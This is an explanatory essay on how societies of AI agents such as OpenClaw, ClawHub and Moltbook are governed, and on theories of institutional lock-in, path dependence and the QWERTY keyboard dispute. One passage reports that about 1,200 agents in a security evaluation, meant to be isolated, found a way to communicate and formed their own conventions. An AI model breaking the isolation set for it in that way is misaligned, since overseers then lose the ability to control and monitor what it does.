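# Early lock-in of governance in AI societies, and when to design their institutions

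## AI societies and the arrangements that govern them

An AI society is a persistent population of AI agents that interact repeatedly under shared rules, norms or standards. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous agent as software in which a large language model keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps towards a user's goal, calls outside tools to carry out the plan, and acts without a person's approval at each step. Once many such agents can find and answer one another, and their owners leave them running, somebody has to decide which agents may join, what they may do to each other, and who removes the ones that cause harm.

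People are deciding how to govern AI societies now, while the populations are young and few outsiders rely on them. Some researchers think this is the right time. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, argues that "institutional design is most effective before social patterns calcify". The worry behind that advice is lock-in, meaning a large, lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of a society will turn out in the long run. If early rules tend to stay, a careless choice could govern a far larger and more capable population later. That is also a reason to hesitate, because rules written in ignorance would stay too.

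The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that a population of agents needs rules of its own even if each agent behaves well, because of the problem of the commons. Agents share tools, finite resources and decision authority, and agents that each respond properly to their own users can still drain what they share or fail to coordinate. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues more broadly that the same population can produce very different results under different institutions, so work on individual models will not be enough.

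### Research populations, open populations and digital minds

The phrase "AI society" covers populations that differ a good deal in who controls them and in what a mistake costs.

Researchers run some AI societies as experiments. The research initiative AI Digest launched the AI Village, where agents built on different companies' models share a group chat, email and documents, and each has its own virtual computer. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following it as an outside observer. The Village started with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day, on goals that last one to three weeks. She compares it to a field site more than to a controlled experiment. She also describes TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents leave written artefacts for their successors, and an experiment in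 which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution for themselves. Because the researchers own these worlds, they can stop one, change a rule and start again, so they lose some time and computing power if a rule is bad.

Open populations have no such owner. Ruan contrasts them with the orchestrated systems that companies had built until then, in which an engineer assigns every agent a role and a sequence of tasks. In an open population, different people deploy agents for different purposes, and the agents meet through shared registries and protocols. Ruan's main case is OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's machine, where it can run commands and edit files, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. In January 2026 the project took its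 present name and opened ClawHub, a registry where people publish packages called "skills" that give agents new abilities.

OpenClaw grew very fast, though its size depends on what one counts. Li and colleagues report more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by late April 2026, but stars are bookmarks and don't show how many agents are running. Ruan gives over 2 million monthly active users and 10,700 published skills for March. When OpenClaw announced its non-profit foundation in the summer, it claimed 4.5 million new agents a week, a self-reported figure that does not subtract agents that have stopped running.

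Many of these agents met on Moltbook, a site like Reddit where software does the posting. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta agreed to buy it in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). On 1 October the platform reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000 (7.3 per cent) had a verified link to a human owner, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. These figures include registered agents whether or not they are active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted roughly 185,000 active agents behind the 4 million posts they analysed.

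Some of the "agents" may also be people. In February, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a given post. Moltbook can now make an account pass a reverse captcha, a test meant to prove that the user is a machine, but Exame points out that a person can set up a program to pass it. Even when an account does belong to an agent, a person tells the agent to read the sign-up instructions and can go on choosing its goals and topics. Moltbook still counts as a society of AI agents under the definition above, which requires repeated interaction under shared rules but doesn't require members to choose their own goals. However, as long as operators steer their agents, anyone who can reach the operators can change what the agents do.

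Writers on macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the very long run, discuss societies of digital minds, which are AI systems or brain emulations that may have interests that matter morally. They might outnumber humans, do most of the world's work, and hold property or votes. No such society exists yet, so claims about these societies rest on argument and on analogy with human institutions and present-day agents. The stakes also differ from those of governing present-day agents. A posting limit on Moltbook restricts a tool and its owner, but the same limit on a digital mind might restrict a being whose own interests matter morally.

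### Formal rules, informal norms and technical standards

A governance arrangement is a formal rule, informal norm, technical standard or allocation of authority that determines who may do what in a society. The economic historian Douglass North distinguished formal rules, which are written down and enforced, from informal norms, which are conventions people follow because others do. Törnberg applies this distinction to AI agents.

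Moltbook's posting limit shows why one needs to know both the published rules and how they are applied. The published rule allows one post every 30 minutes. Exame found three accounts posting about every three minutes, and one account averaged 410 posts a day. Exame could not tell whether these accounts had permission or whether the platform had stopped applying the limit. Either way, a newcomer who had read only the documentation would misjudge what the society allows.

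Norms can also develop that no formal rule provides for. Törnberg describes an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, found a way to communicate and developed their own conventions. Because no one had drafted these conventions, no one could simply repeal them, whereas a written rule can be repealed by whoever wrote it.

Technical standards work differently because software enforces them. Moltbook gives each agent an access key at registration and rejects posts from software without one, so nobody has to threaten or punish anyone. To change such an arrangement, somebody must change the software, and perhaps all the other software that relies on it.

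### One registry rule at three levels

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water, sorted rules by what they decide. Operational rules govern everyday conduct. Collective-choice rules determine who may make or change the operational rules, and how. Constitutional rules determine who gets that power and how the collective-choice rules are made.

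Suppose a developer wants to publish a skill on ClawHub that lets an agent pay invoices. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* policy excludes tools that spend or charge money without clear human approval. If the skill has no approval step, an automated check, a user's report or a staff review may catch the problem. ClawHub may then hide the listing, revoke the publisher's access tokens or, for repeat or severe offenses, ban the publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* page, a publisher whose release was blocked by the scanner can download the results, fix the fault and upload a new version, and a banned publisher can appeal. The approval requirement is an operational rule, and these steps, including the appeal, are also operational because they apply the rule without changing it.

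Suppose that agents come to buy small services from one another thousands of times a day, and their owners tire of approving each purchase. A collective-choice rule determines who may drop the approval requirement. Neither document gives publishers a vote or a procedure for amending the policy, so in practice the decision appears to lie with the registry's staff. The foundation has also convened councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and enterprise deployment, where outside organisations can work on common standards.

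The staff and the councils hold authority that someone else gave them and could take away. OpenClaw is now an American non-profit, but according to its announcement, Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors and has committed to keeping the project independent. These arrangements are constitutional, even though nobody has called them a constitution. They have also changed quickly. According to Li and colleagues, the project went in about three months from a sole maintainer, through a few weeks as an open community without a steering committee, to the announcement of a foundation.

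During the community phase, ClawHub required no code review for new skills. This looks like a default arrangement, the kind a society settles into when nobody chooses one. One consequence was a single campaign in which investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills.

The levels matter because a change at a higher level can leave the lower levels unchanged for a while. If the foundation gave agents a vote on registry policy, the approval rule would stay the same at first. But agents would have a say in later changes to it, which could matter more than any rewording of the rule.

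### Where human law comes in

Rules within an AI society govern what agents may do. Human law about AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, mostly governs the people and companies that build and use the systems. Ruan finds the existing frameworks broadly adequate for orchestrated systems inside one company. But some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal (the person an agent acts for), and an internet-wide population of agents may have neither.

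In practice, the two bodies of rules are connected because humans write both. Developers shape what a model will refuse, operators give agents their instructions, and platform owners decide who gets an account. Regulators can place duties on all of them, and those duties then become rules for agents inside the society. ClawHub already makes human law a condition of publishing by barring skills that infringe copyright or break licence terms. Törnberg wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable for the agents they operate, with records of what those agents did. A legislature that required this would in effect set a membership rule for every registry and forum that agents use.

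It is largely true of the AI Village that no rule can bind for long, because whoever wrote it can rewrite it. This is less true of OpenClaw, whose foundation can amend ClawHub's policy in an afternoon but cannot change every copy of the code. The licence lets anyone modify the software, and Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives. Much of the debate over early design is about whether humans will keep the power to rewrite the rules, and how difficult or expensive doing so will be.

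### What "fully grown" could mean

An AI society is fully grown when its size, capabilities, dependants and settled practices have stopped changing quickly. Present evidence suggests that these level off at different times, so full growth is not a single stage.

Ruan put Moltbook's registrations at over 770,000 in March 2026, and by October they had nearly quadrupled. Over roughly the same months, activity became more concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, whereas the ten busiest accounts in the early viral phase wrote 6 per cent. The topics also shifted from consciousness and invented religion towards engineering and security, so it would be rash to call the site's practices settled.

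An AI society can suddenly become more capable without adding members. OpenClaw works with models from several developers, so an owner can put a stronger model behind an existing account. If many owners did this in the same week, rules that had suited the population might no longer suit it within days.

Outsiders' dependence on an AI society also need not grow with its population. According to IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*, the foundation itself concedes that, almost a year after OpenClaw's launch, few organisations run persistent agents and many IT departments forbid them. A very large population of agents can therefore have few outsiders depending on it. Conversely, a society of a few hundred agents that cleared payments between banks would be tiny but too important to switch off.

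It is better to track the maturity of a society of possible digital minds separately from what people know about its members' moral status. Some would not call such a society mature until people knew whether its members have interests of their own, but this is a fact about human knowledge, which may come decades after the other signs of maturity or never. A society could have stopped growing, do essential work and follow long-settled customs while its makers still cannot say whether its rules govern tools or beings with interests of their own.

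"Early" has no single date, because a rule may arrive after an AI society has gained most of its members but before much depends on it. Anyone who urges designers to act before a society is fully grown should say which kind of growth will make it too late to act. The question is then whether a choice made before that growth still binds the society afterward. ClawHub's approval rule might still stand when agents do most of the buying and selling. Or the rule might vanish within a year, while the arrangement that let a founder and a small staff decide whether to keep it lasts much longer.

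## What it means for an arrangement to be locked in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was "notable uncertainty" before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a realistic chance afterwards. A rule can therefore survive for decades without being locked in, because its long-run future may still be uncertain. The future of a rule can also be locked in before anyone has written it. Human extinction is one of the essay's examples of lock-in. Another is a future in which independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them all again.

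### Whose uncertainty, and how much of it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the uncertainty of an imagined, hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. If they used an actual person's uncertainty, a researcher could lock in a society's future just by learning more about it. When the imagined observer becomes less uncertain, something in the world has changed. Nobody can consult such an observer, so any real claim of lock-in is a guess about what the observer would think.

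The three writers put no number on "notable". Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, is not part of their definition, but it can illustrate a large fall. Suppose four bodies could end up with the final say on a registry's policy: the founder, the foundation's staff, the member organisations or the agents. The entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each outcome. If all four are equally likely, H is 2 bits, the information gained from the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. If the foundation then adopts a charter that raises the staff's chance to 97 per cent and lowers each rival's to 1 per cent, H falls to about 0.24 bits.

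Most people would call that lock-in. Had the staff's chance risen only to 70 per cent, with 10 per cent for each rival, about 1.36 bits of uncertainty would remain, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to call it lock-in. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them for a real registry. The fall in uncertainty may also have no clear date. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe institutions that secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, and end up highly stable without any sharp point at which lock-in happened.

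### Why MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence"

William MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a society that cannot change course, but some of the cases he most wants to cover are ones in which powerful people could change course and never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either. If one describes states loosely, a pleasant society that lasts thousands of years counts as locked in, an example he gives in a footnote to Forethought's collected series, *Better Futures*. If one describes them strictly, a society stuck in endless boom and bust does not count. The definition in terms of uncertainty doesn't require any state to come about and then persist. He argues that what remains is a large amount of predictable path dependence with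 no sharp boundary, and he keeps "lock-in" only as shorthand for that.

His own term applies to an effect that meets three conditions. The effect must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have happened if history had gone another way. It must be extremely persistent, with an expected duration that is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. It must also change how good or bad one should expect even the very distant future to be.

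The definition by Finnveden and his co-authors doesn't include the condition about value, though they say they are mostly concerned with features that are at least somewhat important. Suppose a founder arbitrarily chooses the order of day and month in a registry's records, and every later agent copies it. The format is path-dependent and might last as long as the society does, but almost nothing of value depends on it, whereas much could depend on an equally arbitrary choice about who may vote.

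Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, distinguishes history's effect on what happens next from its effect on the long-run distribution of outcomes. The first can be present at every moment without the second. For example, a forum's moderators might base each decision on their last few, yet end up approving about the same share of posts whatever they did in the first week. Showing that January's decisions influenced February's would establish path dependence but not lock-in.

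Because MacAskill is interested in value, he also uses a different measure, the expected variance in the value of the future. He thinks it will fall by about a third this century, though this is a personal judgement. Variance gives more weight to outcomes whose values are far apart, whereas entropy treats all differences between outcomes alike. If the founder, the staff and the member organisations would all run the registry in much the same way, settling which of them could win would lower the entropy a good deal but the variance hardly at all.

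### Stability, inertia, irreversibility and entrenchment

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature very stable if it is very likely to persist for a very long time. Formation Research, an organisation that studies the risks of lock-in, defines lock-in by stability alone. Its *What is lock-in?* counts a feature as locked in if it stays the same, within reasonable error bounds, over a long interval. The Great Wall of China qualifies, even if some of its bricks have moved. This definition is easier to check than an imaginary observer's forecast. However, it also covers features that were never in much doubt, such as the Earth's temperature, and it leaves out the moment when an outcome becomes nearly certain but has not yet arrived. The organisation's later post, *Here Are The Pathways*, concedes that a definition based on stability is a bit vague and that MacAskill's term may be more precise.

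Inertia slows change without determining its outcome. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, attributes inertia to expensive, long-lived assets. A registry that thousands of programs rely on also has inertia, and a new payment format might take ten years to spread through it. If everyone can see that the new format will spread, the delay does not lock in the old one.

A step is irreversible if it cannot be undone. *Expert Assessment* treats lock-in in roughly this sense, as a past choice that makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, also counts courses of action that are "almost impossible to reverse" among the marks of path-dependent politics. But an irreversible step can widen the range of possible futures. The release of OpenClaw's code was irreversible because nobody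 can recall the copies, and it widened that range because each owner can develop their copy differently.

A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary rule. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the legal rules on elections, repeal and amendment, from functional entrenchment, in which those in power adopt policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. A foundation could entrench its registry policy formally by requiring a three-quarters vote to change it. It could entrench the policy functionally by giving the best places in search results to publishers who like it, so that after a few years fewer influential publishers would oppose it. Both methods make the policy more likely to last, but a crisis can still end an entrenched rule, and an ordinary rule can last for centuries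 because nobody objects to it.

Page uses "lock-in" in a narrower sense, common in the study of technology, for a choice that beats the alternatives only because everyone else has made it. His example is the use of English in American corporate and legal life. He distinguishes this from increasing returns, where a choice becomes more beneficial as more people make it. Lock-in in Page's sense is one reason the observer's forecast might narrow, but there are others, such as force.

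### Values and institutions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about values. They define global value lock-in as a change from a situation where many different values could still end up guiding powerful actors to one where all such actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. They apply the term to periods of at least millions of years. MacAskill likewise thinks the persistence of values matters much more than that of a particular ruler or regime.

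An institution can outlive the values of the people who founded it. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), note that political institutions and religious practices can survive for centuries partly because people can copy constitutions and scriptures unchanged. But a text records only a little of what its writers thought. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise. Later readers make those judgements themselves, so practice can drift far from what the writers wanted. It might drift much less under a constitution that an AGI interpreted and enforced.

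Beliefs can also become fixed without a rule to support them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas becomes dominant and stays dominant. They model how this might happen among people who consult the same AI adviser. Each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random error, and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI pools these reports and announces the result. Each person then treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier report. They therefore count that report twice and pass their inflated confidence back to the AI.

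Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the probability that the estimates converge on the truth is zero. With 100 people, this condition is met if both weights exceed 0.1. The result depends on people never noticing that the AI is echoing their own beliefs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI capabilities that do not come from human data counteract this effect, and that how they interact with the feedback loop remains an open question. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they found lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions came out, but in some cases diversity rose.

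As the people in this model grow more confident, the entropy of their beliefs falls. This entropy measures their own uncertainty about a fact, which can change differently from an outside observer's uncertainty about their future. The observer might know from the start that the group will end up confident and wrong, but have no idea which error it will settle on until the early measurements are in.

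Values and institutions can also keep each other from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions shape users, users shape AI systems, and AI systems shape institutions. It suggests that settled values may be harder to escape for a population in such a loop than for an individual alone. The result is theoretical, but it gives a reason not to assume that a society can correct its values just by rewriting its rules, or its rules just by changing its values.

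### Four hard cases

Suppose a founder could hand control of a registry to its users at any time but never does. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming "almost impossible to change". By that standard, it is doubtful that the founder's control is locked in, because nothing prevents the founder from giving it up. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's wording because it requires specifying who has which options, which is hard to do for, say, an AI system built to dislike certain changes. On their definition, the founder's control is locked in if an observer has become nearly certain that neither the founder nor any successor will give it up. Only the rulers' own decisions could then end it. Such near-certainty is seldom justified with human rulers, because people change their minds and eventually die.

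Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition of lock-in fails to distinguish a rash decision to fix someone's first guess permanently from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to new arguments. Both make the future equally predictable, but a dissenter has much reason to keep arguing only in the thoughtful society.

If a registry's staff and an elected council of agents take turns in power forever, the arrangement may feel to members like the opposite of lock-in. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) represents a system as a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. An equilibrium is a state that always leads back to itself. An orbit is a set of states that the system never leaves and keeps revisiting in full. Which term applies depends on how finely the states are divided. The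 alternation is an orbit if staff rule and council rule are separate states, but an equilibrium if "staff or council" counts as a single state.

Before two regimes began taking turns in power, four were equally likely to rule in some distant year. Now only those two are, and they switch at unpredictable times, so uncertainty about who will rule in that year has fallen from 2 bits to 1. Uncertainty about which two regimes take turns has fallen to zero. The pair is locked in, rather than either regime, so someone who hoped for a third regime has lost more than someone who merely dislikes the present one.

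A constitution's text can change while the same body keeps the power to amend it. Something like this has been true in Britain for centuries. Parliament can change nearly any law by an ordinary vote, and it has held that power for longer than many of its laws have lasted. Who may change the text is therefore close to settled, even though the text itself is open. How far that restricts the text depends on the body's members. If elections keep replacing them, the text could change in almost any direction. If the same few people stay in place with the same opinions, an observer can forecast the text too, however many amendments they pass.

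A rule that lasts fifty years and then vanishes was locked in by Formation Research's definition, if fifty years counts as long enough. It probably was not locked in by the definition based on long-run uncertainty. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021), a mathematical paper, offers a middle position by treating lock-ins as metastable. In its model, a population stays with one of two technologies for a long but finite time, and the paper derives how long it takes to switch.

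A rule's effects may outlast the rule. If for fifty years only agents with wealthy owners could trade in a market, those owners would keep their gains after repeal, and that distribution of property might be what is locked in. MacAskill describes how a short hold on power could also become a long one. Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more, so power that looked temporary in the first ten years could last seventy.

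### Which feature, for how long, against whom, and at what cost

A claim that OpenClaw's governance is already locked in can be tested only if it specifies which feature is locked in. The project's formal structure has changed too quickly to look fixed, but Steinberger's say over technical decisions might last longer.

A claim that an arrangement is locked in also needs to specify for how long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider lock-in over millions of years, whereas ten years could be most of a software registry's life. Ten-year lock-in is far easier to support with evidence and could matter a great deal to the people and agents involved, but it is not evidence about the next million years.

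How locked in an arrangement is also depends on who is trying to change it, and one that some people could easily undo can be practically permanent for others. Steinberger could probably give up his role with a single announcement. A large donor might be able to press him to do so, but an ordinary publisher of skills has little hope of that.

Finally, someone has to estimate how difficult a change would be. Rewording a policy page is easy, while replacing a standard built into other people's software can take a great deal of work. A low probability of change does not by itself show that change is difficult, since an arrangement can be easy to replace and last because the people in charge like it. A reformer who confuses the two situations may spend years making change easier when the obstacle is that the people in charge do not want it.

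## How early choices gain hold in human institutions

In the 1980s the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David tried to explain how a choice of technology that hardly mattered when people made it could become very hard to undo. Their answer was increasing returns, meaning that each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. Political scientists later applied the idea to laws, parties and constitutions. Scholars still argue about how well it applies there, and about whether its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, really demonstrates it.

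### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In an invented example, newcomers arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Each newcomer is equally likely to prefer A or B by 10 points, and each adoption adds one point to that technology's value for later arrivals.

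At first, people choose whichever of technologies A and B they prefer, so the lead changes at random, like the score in a series of coin tosses. Once A is 11 adopters ahead, even a newcomer who prefers B gets one point more from A and chooses it. Everyone afterwards also chooses A, so its lead can only grow. On average, it takes 121 newcomers for one technology to get this far ahead, and chance alone determines which one does.

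A subsidy worth slightly more than one point would win that newcomer back to B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 90 points. This is what Arthur means when he says that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a locked-in path. The winner may also be the worse technology. B might have become far better than A after its first thousand users, but nobody gains by being the first to adopt it.

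In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) had already listed the features of such a process. The outcome may be inefficient even if everyone chooses rationally, it becomes hard to change, and nobody can predict it from supply and demand. Small events do not always average out, which mathematicians call non-ergodicity.

### The Pólya urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with the Pólya urn, which shows how much timing matters. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

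If r of the n balls are red, the chance of drawing red is r/n. The expected red share after the next draw is (r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1), which simplifies to r/n. The same is true of every later draw, so red's expected final share equals its present share.

That forecast starts at 0.5. Suppose the first three draws are all red, which happens one time in four. The urn now holds four red balls and one blue, so the expected final red share rises to 0.8. If the urn had started with fifty balls of each colour, three red draws would have left 53 red balls out of 103 and an expected final share of about 0.515. After those draws, the chance that red ends up in the majority is about 94 per cent in the small urn and 62 per cent in the large one.

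The small urn also shows that lock-in can be gradual. At the start, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On average, the first 18 draws remove nine-tenths of the variance in the final share, and the next 180 remove nine-tenths of what is left.

All this assumes that each draw adds a single ball. If someone added a hundred blue balls at once, red could lose a lead that had looked safe. Wars and revolutions can similarly overturn national constitutions, many of which last less than twenty years.

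Whether one colour takes over depends on the strength of the feedback. In the standard urn, a colour's chance of being drawn equals its share of the balls, and both colours normally keep a lasting share. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls, an urn with 60 red and 40 blue gives red a chance of about 69 per cent. Red's share therefore tends to rise, and one colour ends up with almost the whole urn. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) cites a general theorem by Arthur and two mathematicians, which shows that if increasing returns are unbounded, one colour's share converges to 1 with probability one, though nobody can say beforehand which colour.

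If the chance is proportional to the square root of a colour's share, red's chance in the same urn is about 55 per cent. Because that is below its 60 per cent share, the share drifts back towards a half and the early draws stop mattering. Early adopters attract later ones in all three urns, so we cannot tell from seeing that attraction in a real institution whether the early choices will fade, leave a lasting mixture or decide everything.

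### The dispute over QWERTY

David's example was the typewriter keyboard, whose top row of letters begins QWERTY. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at an early version while rearranging the keys to stop the typebars jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers offered other layouts, including one with a row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, even the main makers of machines with no typebars to jam began offering QWERTY as an option.

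David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and suited Remington's layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had. A system built around QWERTY therefore became cheaper for everyone as it spread. Retraining typists was expensive, while switching a factory to another layout was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s suggesting that retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days.

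Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's keyboard. They retell the case in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), where they criticize a Navy report that compared training on the two keyboards. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a rise of 75 per cent, while 18 given further training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the report measured the Dvorak group from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Starting from that average instead of the first test cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment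 himself.

Strong ran his own test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, an American federal agency. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. This was a better design, but all twenty typists already knew QWERTY, and the group was small, so it provides little evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Other studies that Reason describes found differences of a few percentage points. If QWERTY's disadvantage is no larger than that, it is a poor example of a disastrous lock-in, but the timing of early choices could still explain why it won over another layout about as good.

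Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that writers on path dependence often run together. A town whose founders laid out narrow streets can illustrate all three. In first-degree path dependence, the early choice lasts but does no harm, because the narrow streets serve the town as well as wide ones would. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would, because the founders had never seen a car. In third-degree path dependence, people failed to take a better, feasible course that they knew of or could have known of. The town would be an example if its founders had expected heavy traffic and known that wider streets would repay their cost, or if everyone now agreed that widening the streets was worth the price and still nobody organised it.

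They argue that only third-degree path dependence shows that a market has failed, and they expect it to be rare because people who see a loss have a reason to look for a better arrangement. The distinction matters to anyone writing early rules because more care could have prevented the third-degree mistake but would not have helped founders who had never seen a car. Those founders could still have left room at the roadside.

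David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, accuses these critics of circular reasoning. They treat the failure of rival keyboards as a sign that the rivals were no better, which assumes that a market would have corrected any mistake worth correcting. He also asks why only those who suspect a market failure should have to measure it, when the critics have never shown that actual outcomes are close to the best possible ones. He is right about the argument from failed rivals, but his objection does not apply to Strong's experiment, which measured typing speed directly.

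Laboratory evidence favours the sceptics of lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether people in experimental markets would stay with an inferior product, and found no lasting case. But people in a laboratory don't have years of training to lose by switching, and they can't change the rules in their own favour.

QWERTY may not have been an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Sholes's layout was close to the best for the machine he was building, because it separated the typebars of letters that often occur together, which made jams less likely. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letters with neighbouring typebars came up together 146 times under QWERTY and would have done so 2,358 times under Dvorak's layout.

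This undermines the story that a bad standard was picked by luck, but it doesn't explain why people kept the QWERTY layout once machines no longer jammed in that way. Kay had earlier thought that the history supported David and Arthur, concluding in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) that QWERTY was path dependent and that specific historical circumstances had shaped its course. An institution could have the same history if its founders chose a rule that suited a small, simple society and people kept using it after the conditions that justified it had gone.

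### From technologies to institutions

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets and that less is known about lock-in outside them. Most of the case for institutional lock-in depends on what happens outside those markets.

Arthur named four conditions that produce increasing returns, and as Pierson recounts, Douglass North argued in 1990 that all four apply to institutions. A new commercial court illustrates all four. Its founders must pay for a building and train judges before it hears a case, so sending more cases to it is cheaper than starting another court (set-up costs). Lawyers get better at its procedures with practice (learning). Merchants name the court in their contracts because their trading partners do (coordination). A firm that expects the court to become the usual one will choose it now, which helps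 make the expectation come true (adaptive expectations).

North thought the effect was strongest where many institutions fit together. Organisations form to exploit whatever the existing rules reward. If the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming better at it, and they will then have skills and partners that would lose their value under other rules. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's internal codes to long-lived machinery. He adds that shared experience lets people form consistent expectations of one another, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them.

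Pierson adds that people in authority can change the rules to gain more of it, which has no counterpart in the urn or the keyboard market. A party that narrowly wins an election might redraw the districts, win the next election easily, and then appoint the officials who oversee the one after that. Its opponents may eventually stop contesting seats they cannot win, and an outsider might mistake their absence for consent. When increasing returns come from coordination, most users at least have a reason to stay with the arrangement, but an arrangement that rests on power can become worse for most people while also becoming harder to change.

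Pierson also answers Liebowitz and Margolis. He argues that their optimism depends on investors who can profit from moving people to a better standard, but nobody can patent a better constitution. Political institutions seldom face competitors that would draw away their members, and voters can rarely tell which part of a complicated system caused a bad result. Politicians have short time horizons, and the decision rules of most political institutions favour the status quo. Pierson accepts that mistakes nobody could have avoided may give policymakers little to act on, but they still help to explain why societies developed as they did.

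Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations offers some evidence of persistence. Each association had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that if it was open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. These survival rates are striking, but the study included only groups that had become huge, so it doesn't show how many young associations failed. It also doesn't measure how far the survivors still did what their founders intended.

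### Critical junctures

In the urn, the influence of each draw declines smoothly as the balls accumulate. Historians of institutions more often describe long stable periods broken by short openings. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007) define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period has to be short relative to its effects, so two years of constitutional bargaining can qualify if the result shapes politics for fifty years.

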